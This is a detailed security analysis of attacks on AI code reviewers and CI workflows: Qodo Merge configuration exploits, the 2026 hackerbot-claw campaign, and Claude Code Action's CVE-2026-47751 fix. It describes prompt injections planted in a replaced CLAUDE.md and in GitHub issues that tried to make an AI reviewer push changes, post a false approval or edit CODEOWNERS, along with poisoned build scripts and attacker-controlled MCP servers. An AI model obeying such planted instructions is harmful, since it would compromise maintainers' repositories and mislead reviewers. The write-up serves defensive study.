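Amiet put a template in the file, and Dynaconf replaced the template with the server's environment variables. A comment then triggered the command that displays the current settings. The command left out settings whose names suggested secrets, but the variables were now inside an ordinary text setting, so the service posted them in its reply. They included a key with full administrator rights to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Amiet reported this in April 2025. Qodo pushed a fix the next day, and the open-source version received it in May.

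Some months later, Amiet noticed that a Dynaconf settings file could include other files, including Python files, which Dynaconf executed. Another feature of the service briefly copied a documentation repository the user chose onto the server. Amiet combined the two to run code on the production server. The environment variables still contained the same AWS key, because Qodo hadn't replaced it after the first report.

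Amiet reported the second flaw in September. On October 30 the developer sharoneyal (2025) merged a change that turned off Dynaconf's default loaders and replaced them with a custom one. The new loader accepts only TOML settings files and rejects any that try to include other files or choose their own loader. Qodo also replaced the key.

Qodo and Amiet disagree about how much the key exposed. Qodo told Amiet that the key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. Amiet pointed out that several resources in the account had "prod" in their names, and Qodo replied that these were misnamed. Outsiders can't settle this, but it matters less because the server that ran Amiet's code could reach customers' repositories even without the key. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* confirms that the researcher accessed sensitive credentials and reports no sign that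 anyone else had exploited the flaw.

Reading configuration from the base branch would have helped little in any of these cases, because the malicious setting often came from a place that this defence treats as trusted or doesn't cover.

| Product | Where the hostile setting was | Who could put it there | Would reading the base branch have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | `.rubocop.yml` in a pull request | the owner of any connected repository, and probably outside contributors | only for contributors; an owner could merge the file first |
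| Qodo Merge | a comment | anyone able to comment | no; a comment belongs to no branch |
| Qodo Merge Pro | `.pr_agent.toml` in the repository | the owner of any connected repository | no; an owner controls the base branch |

Qodo tells users to commit `.pr_agent.toml` to the default branch, and Amiet's second attack on the hosted service did not depend on the content of the pull requests. Although a repository's owner has good reason to trust its base branch, a company that lets anyone sign up has no such reason to trust the base branches of its users' repositories.

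### Why reading a settings file can amount to running a program

The danger of a hostile settings file depends on what the tool does with it. Semgrep compares the paths in `.semgrepignore` with the files it is about to scan, so a hostile list can only hide findings. ESLint's settings file is itself a program. `.rubocop.yml` and `.pr_agent.toml` are data files, written in YAML and TOML, but RuboCop loads code named in some entries, and Dynaconf evaluated some values as expressions.

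Toolmakers let settings contain code because a project may want a rule of its own, such as a ban on calling one function from one part of the program, and a short piece of code is often the easiest way to express it. This adds little risk on a developer's own computer, because the same people usually write the settings and the program. But a review service runs the same tool with settings from strangers, which gives them a way into the server.

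BoostSecurity, a software security company, maintains an inventory of these features, *Living Off the Pipeline (LOTP)*, to record how common development tools can run arbitrary code when used on untrusted changes. *LOTP* calls many of the features "RCE-By-Design". RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run code on someone else's machine. Because the tools are working as their makers intended, a project can't simply wait for a patch.

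A guide to the inventory, BoostSecurity's *Exploiting CI/CD with Style(lint)*, identifies custom plugins as the most common route. Its examples include golangci-lint, a linter for Go, and stylelint, which checks web style sheets. The settings file of yarn, a JavaScript package manager, can make yarn replace itself with another program. The guide also covers tools built mainly to run project files, such as `make`, `rake` and `cargo test`. There are also partial cases, such as the linter vale, whose custom styles can leak secrets using symbolic links (files that point to other files).

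Attackers also use configuration files to run code. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* describes a worm that used seven ordinary ones to make developers' own tools start it.

BoostSecurity advises projects to always specify which settings file a tool should use and to keep that file in a directory they control. This would stop a linter from picking up a hostile file in a pull request, but it doesn't help with tests or builds, which run the submitted code anyway. A hosted service also faces a tradeoff that a single project doesn't: if it supplies one fixed file for everybody, its customers lose their own rules.

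Toolmakers can remove some of the danger. BoostSecurity recommends the approach of Trivy, a security scanner that accepts external modules only as WebAssembly, a format for running code in a sandbox. Projects can still add checks, but the modules get no general access to the machine.

### Keeping credentials away from the tools

Amiet considers it practically impossible to block every route to code execution by filtering dangerous settings, because CodeRabbit's tools receive updates and the service adds new ones. For example, RuboCop 1.72 added a plugin system with its own entry in the settings file, and the older way of loading extensions still works. A filter written only for the older entry would miss the new one.

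Amiet advises services to assume that submitted code will run and to keep secrets out of its reach. The tools should run in an isolated environment with only the information they need and none of the service's environment variables. The service should also restrict outgoing connections, or block them entirely if a tool doesn't need the internet, so that code that finds a secret can't send it to an attacker.

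CodeRabbit has since described a similar design in *LLMs Behind Bars*, a set of slides by Pai, one of its engineers. The program that directs the AI reviewer stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. The company starts about 500,000 sandboxes a day, each in roughly 0.7 seconds, so isolating every review is practical at that volume. Pai ranks small virtual machines as stronger barriers than containers and process jails, and the jail that CodeRabbit described in 2025 belongs to the weakest group.

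Some tasks inside a sandbox still need credentials, for example to download a private package. Pai advises, "Assume exfil is always possible", meaning that whatever enters the sandbox may leak. One option is to give the sandbox a fake credential and have a proxy outside swap in the real one as each request leaves. An attacker who copies the fake credential can't use it elsewhere. Code in the sandbox can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy also needs rules about which requests to allow.

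CodeRabbit combines the sandbox with limits on settings. According to CodeRabbit's *RuboCop*, the service generates or wraps the RuboCop settings file and permits 15 named extensions. If a project's file lists any other extension, CodeRabbit skips RuboCop for that run. CodeRabbit similarly checks ESLint settings for unlisted plugins before it installs any packages. This check can't replace the sandbox, because an ESLint settings file that names only approved plugins can still run other code.

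PR-Agent's *Configuration options* likewise describes a loader that rejects directives which could execute code or read arbitrary files. PR-Agent refuses only the unwelcome setting, while CodeRabbit skips the whole tool. Skipping the tool protects CodeRabbit's servers, but a pull request that adds an unlisted extension may then get a review with no RuboCop findings. A maintainer who doesn't notice that the linter was skipped could mistake the absence of findings for a clean result.

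## The hackerbot-claw campaign of 2026: changed build scripts and a replaced instruction file

Amiet tested CodeRabbit and Qodo Merge as a researcher and reported the flaws to the companies. In late February 2026, an attacker using the GitHub account hackerbot-claw exploited the same kind of weakness in live projects, opening pull requests against repositories owned by Microsoft, Datadog, Aqua Security and others. In awesome-go, Akri and Trivy, the pull requests changed scripts or setup files that the projects' automation then ran. In ambient-code/platform, two pull requests replaced the instruction file of an AI reviewer, which refused to follow the new instructions.

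### The account and the size of the campaign

The account was created on February 20, 2026. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. According to Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, an attack-by-attack report from the CI security company StepSecurity, the profile also described the agent as scanning public repositories for 47 known weakness patterns, verifying the matches and trying an exploit.

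An attacker has no reason to describe itself truthfully. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), from another security company, Pillar Security, examines the account's claim about itself. Some of the timing points to automation, such as the 11 seconds between forking a repository and pushing the first change. But someone had manually started 10 of the 69 runs of the workflow that updated the account's profile. About half an hour after the theft of a token from Trivy, the operator also reduced these updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, which left fewer public traces.

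Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and made the strategic decisions, while a language model wrote the attacks and opened the pull requests. The summary of the same article goes further and describes autonomy as highly likely. The degree of autonomy makes little difference to the affected projects, because a person working without AI could have exploited the same workflows.

The published counts of the campaign differ. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the campaign from inside Datadog, a monitoring company, and draws on GitHub's log of the account's activity. In *MegaGame10418*, BoostSecurity relies partly on its own monitoring of forks.

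| Source | Period in 2026 | Pull requests | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | February 21 to March 2 | 12 or more | at least 7 repositories |
| Hamsen and colleagues | February 27 to March 2 | 16 | 9 repositories in 6 organisations |
| BoostSecurity | February 27 to 28 | no total | 8 repositories |
| Cohen | February 20 to 28 | 14 | 6 projects |

Datadog's total is probably the most complete because it comes from the activity log. The log also includes two issues (entries in a project's public list of bugs and requests) and eight comments.

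Sharma gives three figures for how many of the seven repositories ran the attacker's code: at least four, five, and at least six. Much of the difference depends on what counts as success. By Sharma's results, the attacker clearly succeeded at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy, and probably succeeded at one Microsoft and one Datadog repository. At RustPython, a command started but failed. Cohen counts only awesome-go, Akri and Trivy as confirmed. Datadog has since confirmed that the attacker's commands ran in its repository, so at least four cases are certain.

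The attacks on Microsoft, RustPython and Datadog's scanner hid commands in the names of branches or files, so they didn't depend on review configuration.

### Three changed files that ran with the project's credentials

awesome-go is a list of software for the Go programming language, with more than 140,000 stars. One of its workflows checked the quality of every proposed addition. It ran on `pull_request_target`, the trigger that supplies a project's secrets, but copied the pull request's head onto the runner and ran the checking script from that copy. The attacker added code to the script that ran before any of the checks.

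The attacker opened six pull requests in 18 hours. Sharma says the first four failed because of problems fetching the files, while Cohen interprets them as probes to find out which workflows would respond. The fifth ran the attacker's code. The sixth, opened eleven minutes later, also ran it and sent the workflow's token to a server the attacker controlled. Anyone with the token could change the project's files and merge pull requests. Cohen could not establish whether the attacker used the token before it expired.

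Akri, an open-source infrastructure project hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, had a workflow that raised its version number when someone typed a command in a comment on a pull request. The workflow didn't check who had typed the command. It copied the fork's files and ran a version script from them. The attacker added one line to this script, opened a pull request and typed the command. The workflow ran the changed script and failed only later, when it tried to push the result.

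Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner, had a workflow with a comment saying that code from pull requests was "never executed". Cohen explains that this was wrong because the workflow installed Go using a shared setup action, a reusable group of steps stored in the repository, and loaded that action from the pull request's head. An author who edited the action could therefore run commands with the workflow's secrets. The maintainers probably believed the comment. They may not have meant the workflow to run the contributor's program, but its setup steps also came from the pull request.

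Those secrets included a token that worked across Aqua's GitHub organisation. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* found at least 33 workflows using it. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged the vulnerable workflow on November 29, 2025, about three months before the attack.

Sources disagree about which pull request first stole the token. Sharma describes one that hackerbot-claw opened on February 28. Robert, in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs. It shows someone using the token without authorisation from 12:01 UTC on February 27, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request. Another account, MegaGame10418, had opened a pull request just after midnight that day and closed it 61 seconds later, so a maintainer would have had almost no chance to review or merge it. BoostSecurity recovered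 the commit and found that it changed the same setup action. The lead maintainer thinks one attacker probably used both accounts.

The attacks on all three projects are cases of indirect poisoned pipeline execution. Using configuration from the base branch would have blocked these particular edits, because the checking script, the version script and the setup action all belonged to the project and the workflows could have used accepted versions of them. At CodeRabbit, by contrast, the attacker could also own the base branch.

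GitHub's June 2026 change to `actions/checkout` would also have blocked awesome-go's workflow from checking out the pull request's head as it did, and probably Trivy's. It wouldn't have protected Akri, because a comment triggered its workflow.

### What the stolen Trivy token led to

The attacker used the token to push changes to Trivy and, on March 1, to delete its releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. The attacker then made the repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. The US government's vulnerability database also lists malicious versions of Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code (NVD, *CVE-2026-28353*, 2026). According to Cohen, these versions started any of five AI coding agents they found on a developer's computer, with the agents' permission checks turned off, and directed them to collect credentials.

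Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes these events as the start of a longer attack. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some, which still worked. OSV's advisory *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) adds that the replacement took a few days and "was not atomic", meaning the team didn't revoke everything at once. An attacker with one working token could therefore have used it to obtain the new secrets. In an early analysis, BoostSecurity suspected that the team had never replaced the original token.

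On March 19, the attacker published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and changed the version tags of two components that projects use to run Trivy in GitHub Actions. A tag is a label that points to a commit, and many workflows use one to choose which version of a component to run. Aqua reports that the attacker pointed 76 of the 77 tags in the first component and all seven in the second to malicious code. Workflows in other projects then ran this code without any change to their own files. BoostSecurity counted more than 10,000 workflows that referred to the first component, though not all of them would have run during the attack.

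The malicious component collected credentials and then ran the real scan. Users saw the output they expected, so a normal scan result was no evidence that the runner was safe.

Aqua removed the malicious versions within hours, but the attacker still had access. On March 22, two more malicious versions appeared on Docker Hub, and the attacker made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua hired the incident response company Sygnia and by April 1 described the investigation as nearly complete. Aqua found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial products, which it builds separately from GitHub.

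It is less clear who carried out the March attack. The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua considers this attribution plausible but warns that the name could be a false flag. Aqua also treats the February theft and the March releases as stages of one attack, but this doesn't prove that the person behind hackerbot-claw carried out both.

### The replaced CLAUDE.md at ambient-code/platform

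`ambient-code/platform` used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. The review workflow ran on `pull_request_target` and copied the fork's files onto the runner. Claude was prompted to read `CLAUDE.md` as the project's master instructions. Since that file came from the fork, anyone who opened a pull request could write the instructions for reviewing it. The job also had a token with write access to the repository.

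The attacker opened the first hostile pull request on February 28 at about 05:26 UTC, roughly 90 minutes after the commits that vandalised Trivy. It replaced 109 lines of project documentation in `CLAUDE.md` with instructions for Claude, the reviewer, to add a notice to the project's README, commit and push the change, and post a comment falsely declaring the pull request approved. The attacker also mentioned Claude in a comment, which triggered a second workflow.

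The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cohen reports that it identified the attack within 82 seconds. It began its review with a warning that `CLAUDE.md` contained a prompt injection and wrote that it had not followed the instructions. It also wrote that a small edit to another script seemed meant only to make the pull request look legitimate. It warned that if a maintainer merged the change, every later Claude Code session on the project would load the same instructions.

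The attacker tried again 12 minutes later with a second pull request, which presented the instructions as the project's established review guidelines. Sharma obtained an unusually full record of this run because GitHub's job summary preserved the files Claude read, the tools it used and its written reasoning.

Claude first loaded the replacement `CLAUDE.md`, then five legitimate files from the project's `.claude/` directory on topics such as coding standards and security rules. After reading the diff, it concluded that the `CLAUDE.md` in its context was a malicious version from the pull request and decided to ignore it. It posted a review that advised against merging, described the documentation the attacker had deleted, and quoted the hostile instructions. The review took 89 seconds and 14 tool calls, and cost $0.39.

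The model received `CLAUDE.md` as trusted guidance, but the diff was probably an important clue because it showed that the guidance was new and written by the pull request's author. A reviewer that saw only the finished files would have had less reason for suspicion.

Claude recommended closing both pull requests and checking what else the account had done. It also suggested requiring a maintainer's approval for changes to `CLAUDE.md` and adding an automatic check of the file's structure. The project later disabled the review workflow.

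The attack could get this far only because several of the workflow's settings departed from the documentation for Anthropic's GitHub component, Claude Code Action. Sharma compared the two:

| Setting | `ambient-code/platform` | Anthropic's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `pull_request_target` | `pull_request` in every example |
| Access to the repository's files | write | read |
| `allowed_non_write_users` | `*`, which lets any GitHub user start the review | a risky exception to the rule that only people with write access can start it |
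| Files copied onto the runner | the fork's version | no recommendation to copy a fork's version |

A November 2025 copy of claude-code-action's *Security* documentation calls the third setting "a significant security risk" and says it should be used only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that label issues. The log of the ambient-code run also contained a warning that the setting had bypassed the permission check for hackerbot-claw.

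Sharma states that no official example used this setting, but Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer, reports that Anthropic's example for sorting issues let anyone start the workflow. Such an example fits the documented exception, but a maintainer could easily copy the setting into a workflow with more permissions.

### The refusal and the tool list

Claude's refusal to follow the hostile instructions protected the repository, as did the list of permitted commands that the maintainers had set in the workflow. Claude could comment on a pull request, view the pull request and its diff, and list issues, but it could not write files or use Git to commit and push.

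The tool list would therefore have blocked the README edit and the commit even if Claude had tried to obey. This is an inference from the settings, because Claude refused and the list was never tested. The job's token had write access, so its permissions alone would not have prevented a commit.

The tool list limited what a misled reviewer could do to the repository, but it allowed comments because a reviewer has to be able to post them. Claude could therefore have posted the false approval the attacker wanted, and only its refusal prevented this. GitHub doesn't count an ordinary comment as a formal approval, but a busy maintainer might have relied on it.

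Read access can also expose credentials. Microsoft (2026) found that the file-reading tool in Claude Code Action could reach a workflow's credentials, until Anthropic blocked that access in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. A tool list that forbids writing is therefore not enough if the job holds valuable secrets. Microsoft advises treating AI workflows as high-risk if they process untrusted GitHub content and also have secrets, file-reading tools or a way to send information out.

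### How much the two refusals prove

Claude's detection and Datadog's repository rules both held in the campaign, so Sharma overstates the case in calling the detection the only defence that did. The detection was still a real success, because Claude recognised the attack twice, the second time in a less obvious form, even though the hostile text was in a file that its prompt told it to trust.

Two attempts are little evidence of how often such an attack would work. If each attempt had an even chance of success and the outcomes were independent, both would still fail one time in four. An attacker can also keep trying, since opening a pull request is free. At awesome-go, the fifth attempt was the first to succeed.

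Hamsen and colleagues report that an attacker with 100 attempts had an estimated 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5. Against Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the chance was 58.4% after only ten attempts. At least the first figure comes from Anthropic's published tests. None of these models reviewed the ambient-code pull requests, and an attack on a code reviewer may be easier or harder than the attacks in those tests. But because the rates differ between models, we can't assume that other AI reviewers would refuse as Sonnet 4.6 did. A project that switches to a cheaper model may also weaken this defence.

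The attacker also made the task easier for Claude by requesting unauthorised changes to the project in both pull requests. Such requests would look suspicious in any instruction file. An attacker who only wanted a flaw to pass unnoticed could just tell the reviewer to ignore some files or some kinds of problem. Projects often have good reasons for such rules, so a malicious one might read exactly like a legitimate one. To judge the rule, the reviewer needs to know whether the maintainers have accepted it, and can't learn that from the wording.

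In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that an instruction file supplied by a pull request can influence an AI reviewer's decision. This is compatible with the refusals at ambient-code, but it means those refusals don't show that current reviewers reliably ignore such files.

A refusal also helps only when the attack needs the model's cooperation. At ambient-code, Claude would have had to edit the README or post the false approval. At awesome-go, Akri and Trivy, the runner executed the changed files directly, so a warning from an AI reviewer would have been as useless as the one at CodeRabbit. If the ambient-code workflow had also run a build script from the fork, an attacker could have used that script instead of Claude.

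If `CLAUDE.md` had been loaded from the base branch, Claude would not have had to work out which instructions to trust. The hostile text would still have appeared in the diff, where it could also mislead a model, but Claude would have received it as material to review rather than as the project's own guidance.

### How Datadog detected and contained the attacks

Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from its staff and outside contributors. It screens them with BewAIre, an in-house system that uses language models to classify changes as benign or malicious. BewAIre receives changes through GitHub's event feed, and the company's security team investigates any it flags as malicious.

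On February 27 at 05:26:25 UTC, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request against `datadog-iac-scanner`, a tool that checks infrastructure settings. A workflow ran the attacker's command 17 seconds later, but it failed. BewAIre's alert arrived 16 seconds after that. Hackerbot-claw opened a second pull request 18 minutes after the first, and this time the command succeeded. Within about two minutes, the attacker had pushed a new branch with a harmless commit to Datadog's repository.

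The alert was fast, but a workflow can run hostile code before the change is classified. Restrictions that Datadog already had in place limited the damage. The workflow's token could write to files and pull requests, but organisation-wide rules required a pull request for any change to a default branch and restricted changes to tags. Datadog had also barred GitHub Actions from creating or approving pull requests. The attacker could therefore add a branch but not alter the accepted code or a release, and the company found no critical secrets at risk.

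Datadog merged a fix at 16:28 UTC, about 11 hours after the first pull request. According to Sharma, the company limited the workflow to members and owners, changed how it handled file names, and gave eight workflow files read-only access to the repository's contents.

About two hours after the first pull request, the attacker opened two issues, but no pull request, in `datadog-agent`, the repository for Datadog's main monitoring program. Both issues contained prompt injections aimed at a workflow in which Claude assigns new issues to teams. One instructed Claude to add a label to every open issue, and the other instructed it to add a hackerbot-claw entry to `CODEOWNERS`, the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing each part of a project.

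`CODEOWNERS` is review configuration, so the second issue was an attempt to change who would review later pull requests. It would have failed even if Claude had made the edit, because the entry didn't name a valid user. But a stranger who can't write to a repository may try to get an AI agent with file-editing tools to make the change, and the request can come from any text the agent reads.

Claude recognised both injections and carried on with its normal work. The hostile text referred to specific defences in the workflow's prompt, so the attacker apparently knew its contents. Anyone can read a prompt stored in a public repository's workflow file, and could test attacks privately against the same model before opening an issue.

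Datadog also concluded that even if Claude had obeyed and the attacker had run code in this workflow, the attacker could not have reached sensitive secrets, created a pull request or added code to the repository.

Hamsen and colleagues recommend that other projects adopt similar limits. They advise giving the model access only to the files it needs, keeping secrets out of the step where it runs, and checking its output before another step uses it. Their example is a workflow that sorts pull requests into three categories. The model can write only to one file, and the next step stops with an error unless the file contains one of the three permitted words. A successful injection could still put a pull request in the wrong category, but it couldn't use the model's answer to pass a command to the next step.

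## Claude Code Action: restoring agent settings from the base branch

At ambient-code/platform, Claude received a hostile `CLAUDE.md` because the maintainers' workflow copied the fork's files onto the runner. Until March 2026, Claude Code Action could cause a worse problem even if the workflow didn't copy the fork's files. When someone asked Claude to work on a pull request, the action itself checked out the pull request's head branch and started every program listed in one of that branch's settings files. Anthropic fixed this by restoring the settings from the base branch before Claude starts.

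### Three defaults that together ran a stranger's code

The programs were MCP servers, which give an AI agent extra tools, such as a way to search a bug tracker, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* explains that files in a project's folder specify which servers the agent launches on startup. For a server that runs on the same machine as the agent, the file includes the command that starts it, so anyone who can edit the file can choose a command for the agent to run.

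The flaw's number in the public vulnerability catalogue is CVE-2026-47751. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* traces it to three behaviours of the action:

1. It checked out the pull request's head, so the author of the pull request controlled the files in the working directory.
2. It read project settings from the working directory, including `.mcp.json`, where a project lists its MCP servers.
3. It enabled every server on that list.

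Each of the three defaults makes sense separately, but changing any one of them would have prevented the attack. An agent that is going to fix a pull request needs the proposed files, and teams commit their settings so that every session uses them. Claude Code can ask a developer to approve a project's servers, but no one is there to answer during a CI run, so the action approved them all in advance. That would have been harmless if the maintainers had accepted the list of servers, but the action had already checked out the pull request's head, so a stranger could write the list.

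The hostile server would have started along with Claude Code, before the model read anything. The defenses that protected ambient-code, the model's refusal and the short list of permitted commands, would not have stopped it. Comments in the code of Anthropic's fix confirm that Claude Code acts on these settings before it applies any tool permissions.

### Who could exploit the flaw

Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), gives two preconditions for the attack. The attacker had to be able to open a pull request against a repository that used the action, which almost anyone can do on a public project. A privileged user or an automatic trigger then had to start the action on that pull request.

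The second offers little protection. By default, the action runs only when someone with write access asks for a review, but it doesn't check who wrote the files. If Mira opens a pull request from her fork and a maintainer mentions `@claude` in a comment on it, the maintainer passes the check and Mira's files supply the settings. Reviewing a stranger's contribution is an ordinary use of such a tool, so the attacker only had to wait for a maintainer to request a review.

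The trigger also determined what the attacker could steal. GitHub withholds secrets from `pull_request` runs when the pull request comes from a fork, which Anthropic gives as the reason its example review workflow runs only on pull requests from branches in the same repository. A comment triggers the `issue_comment` event instead, and workflows started by that event have access to the secrets. Tenable, the security company that reported the flaw to Anthropic, uses this event as its example in *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). As in the Akri case, GitHub's later change to `actions/checkout` would not have blocked an attack through `issue_comment`.

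Maintainers can also let bots start the action, which doesn't check the repository permissions of the bots they allow. In the security guide for claude-code-action, Anthropic warns that allowing all bots on a public repository may let anyone's GitHub App start the action with its own prompt. A project with that setting could have met the second precondition without a maintainer's involvement.

### A disputed severity

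Tenable reported the flaw on February 12, 2026. The next day, an automated account on HackerOne, the platform that handles Anthropic's vulnerability reports, classified it as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report that day and rated it low severity. Anthropic raised the rating to medium on February 22 and confirmed on March 24 that it had released a fix. Tenable checked the fix the following day, and it seemed to work.

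The medium rating is a score of 5.3 on version 4.0 of CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. GitHub supplied this score, and NVD had not added its own assessment. Tenable's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) also lists a score of 9.8, or critical, under the older CVSS 3. The 9.8 is based on an attacker who needs no privileges and gains full control of the affected system. The 5.3 accounts for the attack's dependence on particular circumstances, with damage rated low for the action itself but high for other systems.

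Neither number suits every project. If a team runs the action only on colleagues' pull requests, an attacker would have to be a colleague or have access to a colleague's account. For a public project whose maintainers regularly ask Claude to look at outside contributions, the special circumstances are routine, and 5.3 seems too low.

Anthropic published its advisory on June 10, eleven weeks after confirming the fix, and the entry in the US database followed on July 16. Projects that used a general label such as `v1` had already received the fix. Projects that specified an exact version had to update it themselves, as with GitHub's change to `actions/checkout`, but Anthropic issued no advisory to alert them during those eleven weeks.

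### Why two versions are named as the fix

Anthropic's advisory lists 1.0.74 as the first fixed version, but Tenable lists 1.0.78. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) links to the 1.0.74 release, and the description of that fix matches the code that restores the settings.

Tenable probably gives 1.0.78 because that was the current version when it retested on March 25. Anthropic had released 1.0.77 around March 22 or 23. Tenable doesn't explain its choice, but nothing indicates that 1.0.74 failed to fix the vulnerability.

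Version 1.0.77 did add a related protection for workflows that let people without write access start Claude. In those workflows, the action removes Anthropic and cloud credentials from the environment of the programs that Claude Code starts, including MCP servers. It leaves the GitHub token in place because helper scripts may need it. This would have reduced what a hostile server could steal in those workflows, but it doesn't apply to the more typical case, where a maintainer with write access asks for the review.

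### What happens before Claude starts

In a pull request run, the action first works out which branch the pull request targets. It then does the following:

1. It downloads the latest commit of the base branch. If the download fails, the run stops with an error before any file has changed.
2. It deletes a fixed list of sensitive files and directories from the working directory.
3. It copies the base branch's version of each one back. If the base branch has no such file, the file stays deleted.
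4. It removes the restored files from Git's list of changes waiting for the next commit.
5. It sets up and starts Claude Code, which now finds the accepted settings.

The action has to delete the proposed files first because copying the accepted files over them would leave in place any file that the pull request had added. If the shop has no `.mcp.json` and Mira adds one, there is no accepted version to overwrite hers. Deleting first is also safer if a file can't be restored, because Claude then gets no settings from that path instead of the pull request's.

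Anthropic replaces the whole `.claude/` directory instead of picking out the dangerous entries. That directory can define hooks, environment variables and commands that fetch credentials, and several of these can run code. Qodo had tried to ban individual setting names, and Amiet got past the ban twice. Replacing whole files removes the need to identify every dangerous setting, as long as the list of files to replace includes the right ones.

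The restore can undo changes that a pull request is meant to make to the settings. Suppose a colleague proposes a new hook in `.claude/settings.json` and asks Claude to correct a spelling mistake in the same pull request. The action has put the old settings back in Claude's working directory, so if Claude then commits every changed file, the commit removes the new hook. Anthropic describes this as a known limitation and accepts it because the restore closes the route to code execution.

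For most pull request events, the action restores settings from the branch that the pull request targets, and the pull request's author chooses that branch. An old release branch could still contain a hook that the maintainers have since removed as unsafe. The attacker couldn't write new settings this way, so the risk is much smaller than before. GitHub removed this weakness from `pull_request_target` in December 2025.

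### Keeping the proposed settings as something to read

After the restore, the working directory no longer contains the pull request's proposed settings. This is a problem for a reviewer because a change to `.claude/settings.json` or `CLAUDE.md` may need the most careful review. Claude can still see the change in the diff, but a diff shows only the altered lines and a few surrounding lines.

By late April, the action therefore copied the proposed versions into a separate directory, `.claude-pr/`, before deleting them. Claude can open and comment on these copies, while Claude Code takes its settings from the restored files. In the notation for sound review, the action computes *R*(*c*, change), where the change still includes *c′*.

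The separation works only if Claude Code never treats a copy as configuration. It loads `CLAUDE.md` files from subdirectories as well as the top directory, so a copy saved as `.claude-pr/CLAUDE.md` could become an instruction file. Renaming each copy is the simplest fix. Symbolic links also need care, because a link in the pull request might point to a file elsewhere on the runner, which a reviewer would then read by opening the copy.

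### How the list grew

NVD's description of the fix mentions only `.claude/` and `.mcp.json`, but the first version of the code restored five paths. The other three were `.claude.json`, `.gitmodules` (which lists other repositories embedded in this one), and `.ripgreprc` (which configures a search program). A comment in the code defined the list as paths that a pull request can control and that Claude Code reads from the working directory at startup. According to the comment, the list omits the `.git` directory because a commit can't place files there, and it omits shell startup files because the shell reads them from the user's home directory.

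`CLAUDE.md` meets both parts of that definition, yet the first list left it out, probably because Anthropic was fixing a code-execution flaw and an instruction file doesn't run code by itself. Anthropic merged the change adding it on April 5, 2026. A project that stayed on version 1.0.74 was therefore safe from CVE-2026-47751, but Claude could still take its instructions from the pull request's `CLAUDE.md`. This matters because Anthropic recommends defining a project's review criteria in the top-level `CLAUDE.md`.

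By the end of April the list had eight entries, including `CLAUDE.local.md` and `.husky`, a directory of scripts that run when someone uses Git. On April 29, *fix* (mahangu, 2026), a proposed change to the action's code, reported that the list still missed `CLAUDE.md` files in subdirectories. Each entry named one exact location, so `CLAUDE.md` matched only the file in the top directory. A large repository often has one such file per package, and a pull request can add more.

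The proposed fix searches both the head and the base branch for files with these names at any depth. It then deletes the head's versions and restores the base branch's, or stops the run if the search fails. It also renames the copies in `.claude-pr/` and skips symbolic links. mahangu had several AI tools review the fix before submitting it, and each round found a different kind of mistake, such as a filter that would have skipped directories with certain names.

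The proposal was still open on May 18, and no later fix has been confirmed, so maintainers who rely on the restore should check whether their version covers subdirectories. The remaining gap is less serious than the original flaw because an instruction file can't start a program, but it can still weaken a review by misleading the model.

### What a list of paths can miss

The restore is complete only if the list includes every file that affects Claude's configuration. Anthropic maintains the list in the action, but the files that get loaded depend on Claude Code, which changes separately. By August 2026, an automated process was updating the action to new versions of Claude Code. Any new version might read a file that isn't on the list, and the restore would leave the head branch's copy in place until somebody noticed. No error would appear, because the action would still restore every listed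 file correctly.

An accepted file can also refer to one that nobody has accepted. Suppose the shop's `CLAUDE.md` contains only an instruction to read `AGENTS.md`, and a hook in its `.claude/settings.json` runs a formatting script. Mira's pull request changes several files, and the action uses the list from April 29.

| File that Mira changes | Version Claude Code meets after the restore |
|---|---|
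| `.mcp.json` | base branch |
| top-level `CLAUDE.md` | base branch |
| `AGENTS.md`, which `CLAUDE.md` points to | head |
| `orders/CLAUDE.md` | head |
| `scripts/format.sh`, which the hook runs | head |

The third row could affect many projects, because Zarzycki found that pointers between the two files are common. If `CLAUDE.md` contains only a pointer to `AGENTS.md`, the action restores the pointer, but the pull request's author still controls the instructions in `AGENTS.md`. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can also read an existing `AGENTS.md` in place of a `CLAUDE.md`, without a pointer.

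The last row is worse, because the hook would run Mira's script on the runner regardless of how Claude judged it. This is indirect poisoned pipeline execution again, except that the agent's settings call the script instead of the workflow file. Adding `scripts/` to the list would help this project, but Anthropic can't know which scripts every other project's hooks call.

Another limit is that the restore protects only what runs after it. Anthropic notes that in the action's lower-level version, the setup steps also run from the working directory. A workflow may also run its own steps before Claude, such as installing the project's packages. If those steps use the pull request's head, its author's code can run before the action restores anything.

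If Claude Code itself listed every file it was about to load as configuration, the list would stay up to date with the program, but it still wouldn't cover the scripts those files call.

### Putting the base branch at the top

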